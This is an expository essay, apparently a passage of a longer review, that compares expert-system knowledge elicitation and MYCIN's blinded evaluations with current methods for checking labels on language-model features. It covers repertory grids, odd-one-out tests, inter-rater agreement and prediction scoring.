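| Andesite, basalt, trachyte | Fine | Fine |
| Dolerite | Medium | Medium |
| Gabbro, granite | Coarse | Coarse |
| Dacite | Fine | Medium |
| Microgranite | Medium | Fine |
| Granodiorite | Coarse | Medium |

The two sessions may have involved different geologists, or one who answered differently on different days. The words "fine", "medium" and "coarse" appeared in both, and the geologists, if there were two, would presumably have agreed that grain size was the right name for the distinction. The labels differed for a third of the rocks, which nobody could have noticed without labelling the same rocks in both sessions. Shadbolt warns that experts may not apply a distinction consistently throughout a session.

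### Repertory grids

The repertory grid comes from the psychology of personality. The engineer asks the expert how two of three items are alike and differ from the third. An astronomer might pair Mercury with Venus, set Jupiter apart, and give size as the reason. The astronomer then rates the other planets for size, for example from 1 to 7, and repeats the process with new sets of three until no further distinctions come to mind. *Rapid Prototyping Techniques for Expert Systems* explains the resulting table in database terms.

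The items are the entities, the distinctions are the attributes, and the ratings are the values. The 1988 paper also describes PLANET, a set of programs that elicits such tables from people and compares them.

A program can then group items with similar ratings. In Shadbolt's planetary example, it paired Jupiter with Saturn at about 82% similarity and Neptune with Uranus at about 88%, then joined the two pairs at about 80%. The expert had not named this group of four, but an astronomer would recognise it as the gas giants. Naming the group still involves a choice, because many astronomers now call Neptune and Uranus ice giants, and the ratings also fit that division.

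Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, had volunteers enter their knowledge of a subject into a computer both through a repertory grid, which uses the three-way question, and by describing a small set of examples. The two methods produced equally accurate knowledge bases, but the grid took more effort.

### Which technique was most efficient?

*The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques* (Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1990) compared structured interviews, protocol analysis, card sorts and laddered grids on classification tasks in two domains, with eight experts in each. Protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four, although engineers commonly used it.

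The 1990 study followed the team's 1987 experiment with students. According to Nicholson, in the 1987 experiment the team rewrote everything they had elicited as rules in near-English and counted how much knowledge each technique produced per unit of time. Experts later rated the rules on a four-point scale from true to false. The team had expected interviews and protocols to bring out knowledge of how to do things, and sorts and grids to bring out knowledge of facts, but the results did not support this.

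A technique can score well on this measure by producing many true but trivial rules. The team did not build working systems from the 1987 rules, so they couldn't tell how often each set would have reached the right answer. A count of rules also reflects little of what protocols record best, such as the order in which an expert asks questions. That information exposed the difference between MYCIN and physicians.

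Burton and colleagues also tried the techniques on people who knew nothing about the domain, and found that these people could build plausible knowledge bases from common sense alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges rules or feature labels by whether they look sensible.

### Two engineers and one transcript

Even with a real expert, the rules depend on the engineer who writes them. In *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques*, Schweickert, Burton and colleagues (1987) tested this on the choice of lighting for industrial inspection. They used a structured interview, a card sort and "twenty questions", in which the expert asks the engineer for information about an unknown problem and the engineer infers rules from the questions.

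Shadbolt prints a session of this kind, in which the problem is to find pencil marks on dark, unfinished wood. After asking about the object's size and the colour of the wood, the expert says that there is a contrast problem and that the next step would be to check whether the graphite reflects light. Shadbolt extracts the rule that contrast is a problem if the fault is black and the object is dark. Another engineer might have written that contrast is a problem if the fault and the object are similar in colour, which also fits the transcript but, unlike Shadbolt's rule, covers chalk marks on pale wood.

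In the 1987 study, two engineers separately extracted rules from the interview and twenty-questions transcripts, and agreed slightly more often on the interview. They settled their differences by discussion, built an expert system, and mailed the agreed rules to the expert, who accepted, rejected or amended each one. The interview and twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. The engineers could implement a smaller share of the twenty-questions rules than of the others. The proportion of rules the expert accepted did not clearly differ between techniques.

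The procedure uses agreement between the engineers to check that the transcript leaves little room for interpretation, and the expert's answers to check whether their interpretation is right. But the expert received only the agreed rules, so her answers couldn't show whether discussion had improved the rules or had led the engineers to drop a better version.

Two people could use the same method to label a feature, working separately from different samples of passages. No expert could approve their labels, so they would have to replace that last step with tests on the model. Their disagreements would help them choose the tests. If one person labelled feature 11,402 "deception" and the other "secrecy", they could test it on a polite lie that involves no secret and a recipe with a secret ingredient. If they discussed the labels first and settled on "deception and secrecy", they might never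 run either test.

### Names for predicates that a program invented

Some programs of the 1980s created predicates that nobody had named, which is closer to the situation with features. *Machine Invention of First-Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) described CIGOL, a program that learned logical rules from examples. It searched for new predicates that would make its rules more compact and prompted the user to name them.

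Suppose that a program has four rules for grandparents: a father's father, a father's mother, a mother's father and a mother's mother. It can invent a predicate *p1*(*X*, *Y*), which is true if *X* is the father or the mother of *Y*, and replace the four rules with one:

*grandparent*(*X*, *Z*) if *p1*(*X*, *Y*) and *p1*(*Y*, *Z*)

A user would recognise *p1* as "parent". The program works equally well with either name, but people may not understand it equally well with both. *How Does Predicate Invention Affect Human Comprehensibility?* (Schmid, Muggleton and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people understood logic programs with and without invented predicates, and found that comprehension depended on the program's complexity and on whether it contained anonymous predicate names. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), by the same group, reported that people who could not learn a relational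 concept from examples could apply it correctly when given the program's definition.

Someone who names *p1* can read its whole definition and check that "parent" fits. A feature also has an exact definition, but it consists of thousands of numbers, so the labeller has to guess the meaning from examples. The 2018 result suggests that guessing from examples is harder, at least for some concepts.

### Odd-one-out tests on features

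Researchers can check whether a feature's examples have anything in common before trying to name the feature. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, adapted a test from research on topic models, which group words that tend to occur together. In the original test, people picked the word that didn't belong in a group.

Paulo and Belrose showed a judge five short passages. Four activated the feature being tested, and the activating words were highlighted. The fifth, the intruder, activated other features instead. Random words in it were highlighted so that it would not stand out. The judge had to find the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers did the task themselves for 105 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, and then gave it to several language models.

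The human judges found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four passages came from the strongest tenth of the feature's activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Across features, their scores correlated at 0.83 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human judges' scores correlated at 0.87, although each judge had seen only three to five sets of passages per feature.

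In a variation, all five passages activated the feature, but one did so at a different strength. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating passage among four strongly activating ones 51% of the time, but found a strong one among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features cannot be simple on-off signals with a single meaning, which is another reason not to label a feature using only the passages that activate it most strongly.

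Judges who pass the test have seen a pattern, but they may not have seen the same one. If the four passages for feature 11,402 all involved lies about secrets and the intruder was about crop yields, a judge thinking of "deception" and a judge thinking of "secrecy" would both choose correctly. The intruders came from passages that activated other features, so few of them are likely to have been close negatives. A researcher could make the test more like a repertory grid by asking the judges how the four passages differ from the fifth. Paulo and Belrose left names out because they consider a feature interpretable if people can recognise its examples, even if they can't describe it.

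### Comparing neurons with people's similarity judgements

A card sort shows which concepts an expert groups together, and researchers can look for the same groupings inside a model. In *ExpertLens*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons responsible for particular concepts, such as "cat", and used them to reconstruct how the model organises those concepts. They compared the result with an organisation inferred from people's behaviour. The model matched people as closely as people matched each other, and significantly more closely than sparse autoencoder features did. The match was also stable across models and datasets.

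This is good evidence that the neurons carry information about how concepts relate, but weaker evidence for any single name. Neurons labelled "cat" that actually responded to all pets would still resemble the "dog" neurons more than the "hammer" neurons. The researchers also started with a concept and searched for neurons to match it, whereas an auditor with an unlabelled feature has to work out which concept it matches. The researchers' method can't reveal a feature for which people have no concept.

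### Reclassifying 91 features

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) checked their readings of features against those of a judge who had not seen theirs. They trained sparse autoencoders on the part of a language model that scores each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and interpreted each feature from the tokens most closely associated with it. One feature's tokens include "mosquito", "flea" and "malaria", and another's are all single capital letters.

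A language model drafted the labels. One of the researchers then rated each feature in the paper's figures as coherent, ambiguous or "token form", meaning that the feature's tokens share only something like capitalisation or spacing. For the check, the researchers gave the top 20 tokens of each feature to another model, gpt-5.6-sol, and hid the researcher's labels and the claims the features were meant to support. They ran the model three times with the same prompt and feature order, using a fresh context each time.

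The three runs gave the same answer for 85 of the 91 features (93.4%). Some features appeared in more than one figure, making 99 appearances in total. The majority answer matched the researcher's rating less often, on 81 of the 99 appearances (81.8%). In most of the other 18, the model called the feature coherent.

We can't conclude that the researcher was right and the model wrong. The researcher knew what the figures were supposed to show, which could have influenced the ratings. The task was also easier than naming, since two judges can both call a feature coherent while having different meanings in mind. A coherent feature may also be irrelevant to the claim it is used to support. One feature associated with "happy" and "happily" slightly raised the score of "guilty" in a sentence about a jury. The researcher and his colleagues judged that the feature had little to do with the legal sense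 of "guilty" and did not count it as support for their interpretation.

### Why repeated agreement can be misleading

Three runs of one model have the same training and, in this case, saw the same tokens in the same order. Anything that misleads one run is likely to mislead the others. Suppose that for a proportion *s* of features, something common to all the runs leads them to the same wrong answer. On the rest, each run makes an independent mistake with probability *e*. Ignoring the rare cases where independent mistakes coincide, the probability that all three agree is:

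*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *e*)³

With invented values of 15% for *s* and 2% for *e*, the runs would be unanimous on about 95% of features, but their majority answer would be right on only about 85%. More runs would reduce the effect of the independent mistakes but not the shared ones. The next section covers how much agreement to expect by chance.

People can share a bias too. If two novices in Burton and colleagues' study had written similar rules, it would probably have been because they shared the same common sense, since neither knew the subject. Two people who label a feature from the same twenty passages could agree for a similar reason.

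Researchers can look for a shared bias by changing what the judges have in common. For example, they can use a model from another developer, draw a new sample of passages, shuffle the order or ask people. Paulo and Belrose found that the scores of the stronger language models correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with each other and at 0.76 to 0.83 with human scores. The difference could mean the models share habits that people don't, but the human scores were also less precise, because people saw 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature and the models saw 100.

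Researchers can also retrain the autoencoder, much like asking an expert to sort the cards again. He and colleagues retrained it from different random starting points and found that one feature's tokens could be spread across several features in another run. Together, up to three features from another run recovered a median of 83 to 90% of a feature's top tokens, compared with 25% for control groups. If feature 11,402 split this way, one of the new features might respond to lies and another to secrets. Three judges who had agreed on "deception" would then have named a grouping that depended partly on chance.

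## Blind judging by experts

Agreement between two judges can come from a shared bias, and judges can also disagree about work that most specialists would call competent. MYCIN's builders discovered the second problem when they asked physicians to assess the program's advice, and they needed three evaluations to work out how to interpret an approval rating.

### Two evaluations with the same result

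By 1973 MYCIN's builders had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through the program, revising its rules whenever they found a problem. Their chapter *The Problem of Evaluation* describes the formal test that followed. Shortliffe asked five infectious disease specialists at Stanford to review 15 cases. Each ran one case on MYCIN and read printouts of its questions and advice for the other 14. They judged several steps separately, including whether the patient needed treatment, which organisms mattered, what those organisms were and which drugs to give.

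MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75%. The builders wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients, but they didn't know what rating a good human consultant would get. The specialists knew they were assessing a program and seemed to apply different, perhaps stricter, standards. They also complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a printout. Critics wanted judges from outside Stanford, because prescribing habits and drug resistance vary by region.

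For the second evaluation, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited five specialists from Stanford and five from elsewhere, paid them a small fee and gave them copies of the patients' charts. The rules had improved considerably, but approval was again about 75%. Some evaluators took more than a year to return their forms. The evaluators still knew that the advice came from a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". The builders began to wonder whether 75% was close to the highest approval anyone could get.

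MYCIN's builders used the specialists' judgement as their gold standard, so they counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the specialists, even when the specialists were all wrong. They couldn't judge MYCIN's advice by what happened to the patients, because some patients die despite the best available treatment and others recover despite the wrong drug. The laboratory might also find a rare organism that no specialist would have expected.

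### Hiding the program among nine people

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports the third evaluation, which concerned meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult and varied cases. MYCIN, five faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

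The researchers put the prescriptions in a standard format and a random order, then sent them to eight specialists at other institutions. These judges did not know who had written each prescription, or that a computer had written any of them. For each case, the researchers asked the judges to record their own choice of treatment first, then rate each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. This produced 800 ratings.

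| Prescriber | Ratings of equivalent or acceptable | Cases approved by at least five judges | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists (mean) | 55.5% | 4.4 of 10 | 0.4 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

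MYCIN scored highest, but it was only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty specialist. The statistical test that Yu and colleagues report shows that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but it doesn't show that MYCIN was better than any particular specialist. The student came last, which suggests that the judges were responding to competence even though they didn't know who the prescribers were.

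The last column shows why the researchers didn't rely only on whether the drugs would have worked. The treatment actually given has a perfect score there because the hospital's physicians often prescribed several broad drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

The study also gave the builders the comparison they had lacked. The best faculty specialist in the table scored 62.5%, so a target of 90% had been unrealistic. (*The Problem of Evaluation* puts the best faculty ratings at 70 to 80%, which is higher than the published table shows.)

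### How much the judges agreed

Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalysed the 800 ratings in 1979. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports that judges had rejected a treatment identical to their own in 15 ratings, and had rated identical treatments for the same patient differently in another 22. These 37 inconsistent ratings are 4.6% of the total. Some judges had apparently considered the dose, although their instructions were to judge only the choice of drug.

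Disagreement between judges was a much larger problem. Letsinger called a prescription undecided if three, four or five of the eight judges accepted it, and 53 of the 100 prescriptions were undecided. If the judges had accepted prescriptions at random, at the same overall rate, about 70 would have been undecided. In one case, MYCIN and four judges chose penicillin alone, while the other four wanted to add a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

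On average, two judges gave the same verdict on 59.1% of prescriptions. To interpret this figure, we need to know how often they would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*<sub>o</sub> with the agreement expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The judges accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions, or 53.5%. If each of them accepts at that rate, the probability that two of them agree by chance is the probability that both accept plus the probability that both reject:

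*p*<sub>e</sub> = 0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.50

Kappa is then (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502), or about 0.18. The 53.5% comes from the table in Yu and colleagues. The later chapter gives the prescribers' mean score as 0.585, which doesn't match that table and would lower kappa to about 0.16.

Letsinger checked whether the disagreement came mostly from a few strange cases or unusual prescribers, from some judges being more lenient than others, or from judges belonging to rival schools. None of these explained much of it. The judges could still separate the student from the faculty because each prescriber's score was the average of 80 ratings, but their verdict on any single prescription was unreliable.

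The reanalysis also found a weakness in the blinding. The judges' own treatments, which Letsinger scored by the other judges' ratings, averaged 69.9%, well above the Stanford faculty's. The judges may have been better than the faculty. But they could also have turned the page and read the ten prescriptions before writing their own, and the list may have reminded them of options that the faculty had to think of unaided.

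### What approval of the advice leaves untested

The judges saw drugs and doses but not MYCIN's rules or questions, so their approval is no evidence that its terms meant what specialists mean by them. Suppose an engineer had written rules in which "immunosuppressed" covered only patients taking drugs that weaken the immune system, while the physicians answering MYCIN's questions also counted patients with severe diabetes. The two meanings might lead to the same prescription for all ten patients.

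In the first evaluation, judges assessed the program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final treatment. The blinded study was quicker to complete and removed an important source of bias, but it tested only the final treatment. The protocols that led to NEOMYCIN later showed that a program could give good advice without reasoning like a physician.

In their survey *Expert system verification and validation*, O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993) distinguish checking whether a system makes the right decisions from checking whether it makes them "for the right reasons". They recommend blinding for the first kind of check, since judges may expect too much of a computer or mark down a solution from a rival school of thought. Even with blinding, checking the decisions doesn't test the reasons behind them.

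A feature label is more like one of MYCIN's terms than its advice, so judges who rate the label are judging the meaning directly. But nobody knows a given feature as well as MYCIN's judges knew meningitis.

### Asking crowd workers about pictures

One solution is to give people only the part of the task they are qualified to do. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this for neurons in image models. In earlier studies, crowd workers judged only whether a label fitted the images that activated a neuron most strongly.

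Oikarinen and colleagues instead gave each worker 15 images and a label, such as "lizard", and asked which images contained the thing named. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations, so nobody had to form an opinion about the neuron.

This is expensive to do thoroughly. Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of images may contain no lizards at all. The researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text, to estimate where the concept would appear. They then sampled images in proportion to

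|*a*(*x*) · *c*(*x*)|

where *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on image *x* and *c*(*x*) is SigLIP's estimate, both measured relative to their averages. A small added constant gives every image some chance of selection. When calculating the correlation, the researchers gave less weight to the kinds of images they had oversampled. They needed about 30 times fewer images than with uniform sampling.

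Workers also made mistakes on about 13% of images, which matters most for rare concepts. If 1% of images contain a lizard and one worker reports a lizard, the probability that the image contains one is only about 6%. If a second worker independently agrees, the probability rises to about 31%. The researchers combined the workers' answers with this kind of calculation, using SigLIP's estimate as the starting probability. Together, the two methods reduced the cost of the study from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

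They tested five labelling methods on 100 random neurons from each of two models, giving 1,000 pairs of neuron and label. Linear Explanations, which chooses concepts to fit a neuron's whole range of activations, had the highest average correlation between its labels and the neurons' activations, but at 0.19 this was still weak. CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words using a model trained on images and text, had 0.16, and the other three had about 0.12. Two of those three used large language models, and the researchers suspect that concentrating on the strongest activations made their labels too specific.

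SigLIP helped generate the winning labels, choose the images and combine the ratings, so it could have biased the results towards those labels. When the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations still came first for both models, but by a smaller margin. They also warn that crowd workers lack specialist knowledge, which could favour simple labels, and suggest recruiting experts for labels in technical fields.

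### Human experts who scored below the automatic methods

In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels written by people with labels from Delphi, a widely used program that labels features with a language model. They used the first 50 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and judged that 19 of Delphi's labels (38%) failed at least one of their criteria.

| Problem | Number of labels |
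|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input when the feature was mainly about the output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One of the factually wrong labels said a feature detected "short substrings", when it responded to tokens ending in "u". One of the long labels used 89 words for a pattern that a person described in 14. Without the three labels that were merely hard to read, the failure rate is 32%.

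This part of the study resembles MYCIN's first evaluation. The judges knew which labels came from the program and had written the criteria themselves. The study doesn't report how often labels written by people would fail the same criteria, so there is no human figure to compare with the 38%.

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared people with automatic methods in a different way. Interpretability researchers wrote labels for 27 features after testing their own prompts and artificially changing the features' activations. A language model then used each label to predict which sentences would activate the feature, a scoring method covered in the next section. The human labels scored 58%, compared with 85% for Delphi's labels and 81% for those of an AI agent that could run experiments. Averaged across three scores, the human labels got 68%, Delphi's 84% and the agent's 82%.

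Several details suggest the scoring was at fault. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Even if those extra phrases were wrong, the correct mention of "so far" should still have helped the grader with most of the same sentences. Another human label scored 30.5%, below chance, although it had worked when people tested it by hand. A third described what the feature made the model likely to write next, which helps little in predicting which sentences activate it.

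The grader was Claude Haiku 4.5, which had also written the automatic labels, so it may have found labels in its own style easier to use. As the researchers revised the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because labels in that style scored higher.

The researchers also suggest that some features may have no short, accurate description, because more than 98% of a feature's activations are weaker than the ones in the top examples and look much noisier. That could explain why every method did worse on features whose activations were spread over many different tokens, but it doesn't explain the gap between people and programs. On the five features most closely tied to a single token, which should have been the easiest to describe, the human labels scored 70% and the agent's scored 92%.

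The human labels could still have been worse. The claim that they were better rests mainly on the criteria their writers tried to meet, and no independent judge compared the labels without knowing their source. To tell which explanation was right, the researchers could have given the same labels and sentences to human graders. The experts would be at fault if people also predicted better from Delphi's labels, and the language model would be at fault if people predicted better from the experts' labels.

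### Physicians, pathologists and chess players

Researchers have begun to ask human specialists about the features of models that work in their fields. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict outcomes such as death in intensive care. A language model labelled each feature using its main medical variables, its relationship to mortality and up to ten patients' records. Four clinicians with at least ten years' experience then saw the same information and rated a random sample of 30 labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful).

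The clinicians' average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and none gave any label a 1. However, weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, was only 0.11 to 0.47 for pairs of clinicians. Both results are possible because 78% of all ratings were 4 or 5. Judges who approve nearly everything will often agree, but they may still disagree about which labels are weak.

The clinicians questioned labels that named a specific cause, such as "Cardiogenic Shock" (shock caused by heart failure), when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock. But the researchers don't report testing any deliberately wrong labels, so we can't tell how "Septic Shock" would have scored on the same evidence. In a separate comparison of written explanations, those based on the new features lost much of their advantage in persuading readers when the researchers removed the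 labels.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) asked five medical experts to predict a feature's behavior rather than approve its description. The experts read the description and a passage, then estimated whether the passage would activate the feature. Their average answer was right for 27 of 30 passages. This is strong evidence that people can use such labels, but it provides little evidence about typical features, because the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best automatic scores.

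In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had three chess players rate parts of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program. The players didn't know whether they were rating ordinary neurons or features from two kinds of sparse replacement for the program's layers. On a five-point scale for how consistent the activations were, features from the two kinds of replacement averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while neurons averaged 2.05. The low score for neurons shows that the players weren't approving everything, a possibility that the clinicians' study can't rule out.

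But the players rated consistency, not whether a name was correct. Lin and colleagues checked some names separately by writing exact chess rules for them. A feature named for the opposing queen's threats of checkmate matched its rule on 67% of the squares where it was active, but it was active on only 10% of the squares that fitted the rule. The researchers attribute low figures like the 10% to rules that are broader than the features.

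Pathologists had a different role in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, where Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) studied how to grade prostate cancer. Panels of three pathologists had outlined types of tissue in samples, and the researchers trained an autoencoder further so that some of its features would match the outlines. This named 69 of its 2,048 features. The names came from the pathologists before anyone looked at the features, so the method can't name a pattern they didn't outline.

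The researchers also compared the whole system with three pathologists. On images from one scanner, its grades agreed with theirs about as closely as the pathologists agreed with each other. MYCIN's first two evaluations lacked this comparison. Like MYCIN's rating, it applies to the system's final output and not to the names given to its internal units.

In biology, researchers can check features against databases compiled by specialists. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features with 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of protein annotations, and found reasonable matches for 233 of them. Asking biologists whether a description is plausible would be a poor substitute, because if they read only the description, they would have no reason to object to one that is coherent but false. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of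 Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a description can sound coherent and still be verifiably false, for instance when it mentions a pattern at one end of a protein but the feature is also active at the other end.

### A blinded test for labels

None of these studies gave specialists a mix of automatic labels, human labels and decoys for the same features. A test modelled on the meningitis study could do this, although the case for applying that study's method here rests on analogy. For example, the judges might see four labels for feature 11,402.

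| Label | Source | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | A language model | It is the label under test |
| "One person misleading another" | A person who saw the same examples | It shows how well people do at the task |
| "Secrecy" | A close decoy | It shows whether judges notice a small difference in meaning |
| "Farming" | The label of an unrelated feature | It shows whether judges approve almost anything |

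The researchers would choose features at random and draw new passages that none of the labellers had seen. These should include weak activations and close negatives, such as the recipe with a secret ingredient. Software would show each judge the passages, marked with the feature's activations, and reveal the other four labels only after the judge had entered one. The judges would then use the same three ratings as MYCIN's judges.

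The labels would need the same length and style, because a judge could easily tell that a program had written a long list of tokens. Repeating a few items later would measure each judge's consistency. Some of the features could come from an autoencoder with random directions, which Korznikov and colleagues found could score almost as well as a trained one. These features would serve as a comparison, as ordinary neurons did in the chess study.

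With 40 features, four labels each and six judges, the study would produce 960 ratings. Suppose the judges accepted 70% of the automatic labels. If they also accepted 72% of the human labels, 20% of the close decoys and 3% of the unrelated labels, the automatic labels would be about as good as the human ones. If they instead accepted 65% of the close decoys, the 70% would show only that the automatic labels were roughly on the right subject, and an auditor couldn't rely on them to distinguish "deception" from "secrecy".

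A close decoy might also be the better label. If most judges preferred the decoy "secrecy" for feature 11,402, the researchers should test both labels on new passages before counting the judges' choice as a mistake.

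## Prediction on new cases

Researchers can also test a rule or a label on cases that nobody used when writing it. They work out what it implies about each case and compare that with what the expert or the model did, so nobody has to judge whether it sounds right. In an early study of this kind, on soybean diseases, rules that a program had learned from experts' diagnoses did much better than rules written from the experts' own accounts.

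### Two sets of rules for soybean diseases

*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes PLANT/ds, an expert system that suggested a diagnosis based on growers' answers to questions about a diseased plant and its surroundings. It had two separate sets of rules. A learning program induced one set from a few hundred cases that plant pathologists had diagnosed. The researchers wrote the other set by formalising the pathologists' descriptions of how they make diagnoses.

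An induced rule is a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions joined by "and". The rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives. One has eight conditions, including minor damage, discoloured seeds and plants of normal height. The other has three: normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size.

The pathologists considered some symptoms more important than others, so their rules needed a different form. Each rule could have a group of significant conditions and a group of confirmatory ones. A condition usually counts as 1 if the plant meets it and 0 if not, with values in between for things like a month in which the disease is less common. The program then calculates a degree of evidence for the disease:

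evidence = 0.8 × (average of significant conditions) + 0.2 × (average of confirmatory conditions)

Michalski and colleagues work through the case of a plant in August with abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper leaf surface, and normal rainfall and temperature. The plant meets all three significant conditions for powdery mildew but only one of the two confirmatory conditions, because rainfall is not below normal. Powdery mildew's evidence score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Downy mildew scores 0.79, because the plant meets most of its rule's conditions but has mildew on the wrong side of the leaf. The program puts powdery mildew first and lists downy mildew as an alternative, since its score is within 0.2 of the highest. It drops any disease that scores below 0.65.

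The researchers ran both sets of rules on 340 cases.

| | Rules from pathologists' accounts | Rules induced from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right disease listed first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Right disease listed first or as an alternative | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of alternatives per case | 2.90 | 2.64 |
| Minimum evidence required | 0.65 | 0.80 |

### Did the pathologists misdescribe their own practice?

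The pathologists may have been good at diagnosis but bad at explaining how they did it, which would fit Nisbett and Wilson's view of self-reports. Other explanations are possible.

Most of the gap comes from the order of the list. In about a quarter of the cases, the pathologists' rules included the right disease but did not rank it first. The conditions the pathologists named were evidently good enough to find the right disease, along with a couple of others. The order also depended on how the researchers chose to combine those conditions in the program.

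The formula did not always reflect what the rules were supposed to mean. Michalski and colleagues write that if any significant condition for downy mildew is missing, the plant probably has something else. In their example one is missing, yet downy mildew still scores 0.79, because the program averages the conditions and this rule has many of them. One missing condition lowers the score for powdery mildew more, since its rule has only three significant conditions. If the mildew were on the lower surface, powdery mildew would score 0.64 and the program would drop it. Pathologists did not choose this difference between the two diseases. The program also averaged the conditions in the induced rules, but the learning program had selected those conditions to fit diagnosed cases.

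The weights are another possible cause. The researchers assumed the values 0.8 and 0.2 and used them for every disease. They found the minimum scores and the best ways of combining conditions by experiment. If they used the 340 test cases in those experiments, the results for both sets of rules are probably too high.

The choice of cases may also have favoured the induced rules. A learning program can pick up accidental patterns in a collection, such as wet weather in the year when most cases of one disease occurred. Those patterns will still hold in test cases from the same collection, whereas a pathologist's account draws on experience from other years and places.

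Bloedorn and Edwards (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, report some conflicts between the rules and the data. Edwards had reanalysed a public copy of the cases, with 290 for training and 340 for testing. The pathologists' rule for rhizoctonia root rot required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases in the copy had above-normal rainfall. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. Four of the ten cases in the public copy had low rainfall and none had high rainfall. In another file, from Michalski, eight of the 17 cases had high rainfall and none had low. Edwards could not tell which file was correct.

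The pathologists may have been wrong about the rainfall, but someone could also have reversed a sign in a rule or a code in the data. Edwards found 144 plants listed as having a "normal" stem and also as having fallen over, and concluded that whoever prepared the file had probably swapped "yes" and "no". Correcting this and other contradictions hardly changed the average accuracy of the pathologists' rules. But Edwards could not reproduce the published results by hand, even for simple rules, and suspected that the public copy differed from the original data.

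To separate these explanations, researchers could keep every condition the pathologists named and let a program learn only the weights from the training cases. If the right disease then came first in more than 90% of test cases, the original weights were probably wrong. If the figure stayed near 72%, the pathologists had probably left out or misstated something.

Poor scores for feature labels can be ambiguous in the same way, as they were for the human labels in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study.

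### Scoring a label by its predictions

To score a label, researchers record which of a set of new texts activate the feature. They then show a judge, usually a language model, the label and the texts but not the activations. The judge picks the texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and the researchers compare these picks with the texts that did activate it.

Precision is the share of the judge's picks that really do activate the feature. Recall is the share of activating texts that the judge picked:

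precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*)

recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of correct picks, *FP* the number of incorrect picks, and *FN* the number of activating texts that the judge missed. If the judge applies the label correctly, low precision means the label is too broad and low recall means it is too narrow. These measures correspond to Feldhus and Kopf's purity and coverage.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron for pets is active on the dogs and the cat. The last column of the table shows the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

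| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

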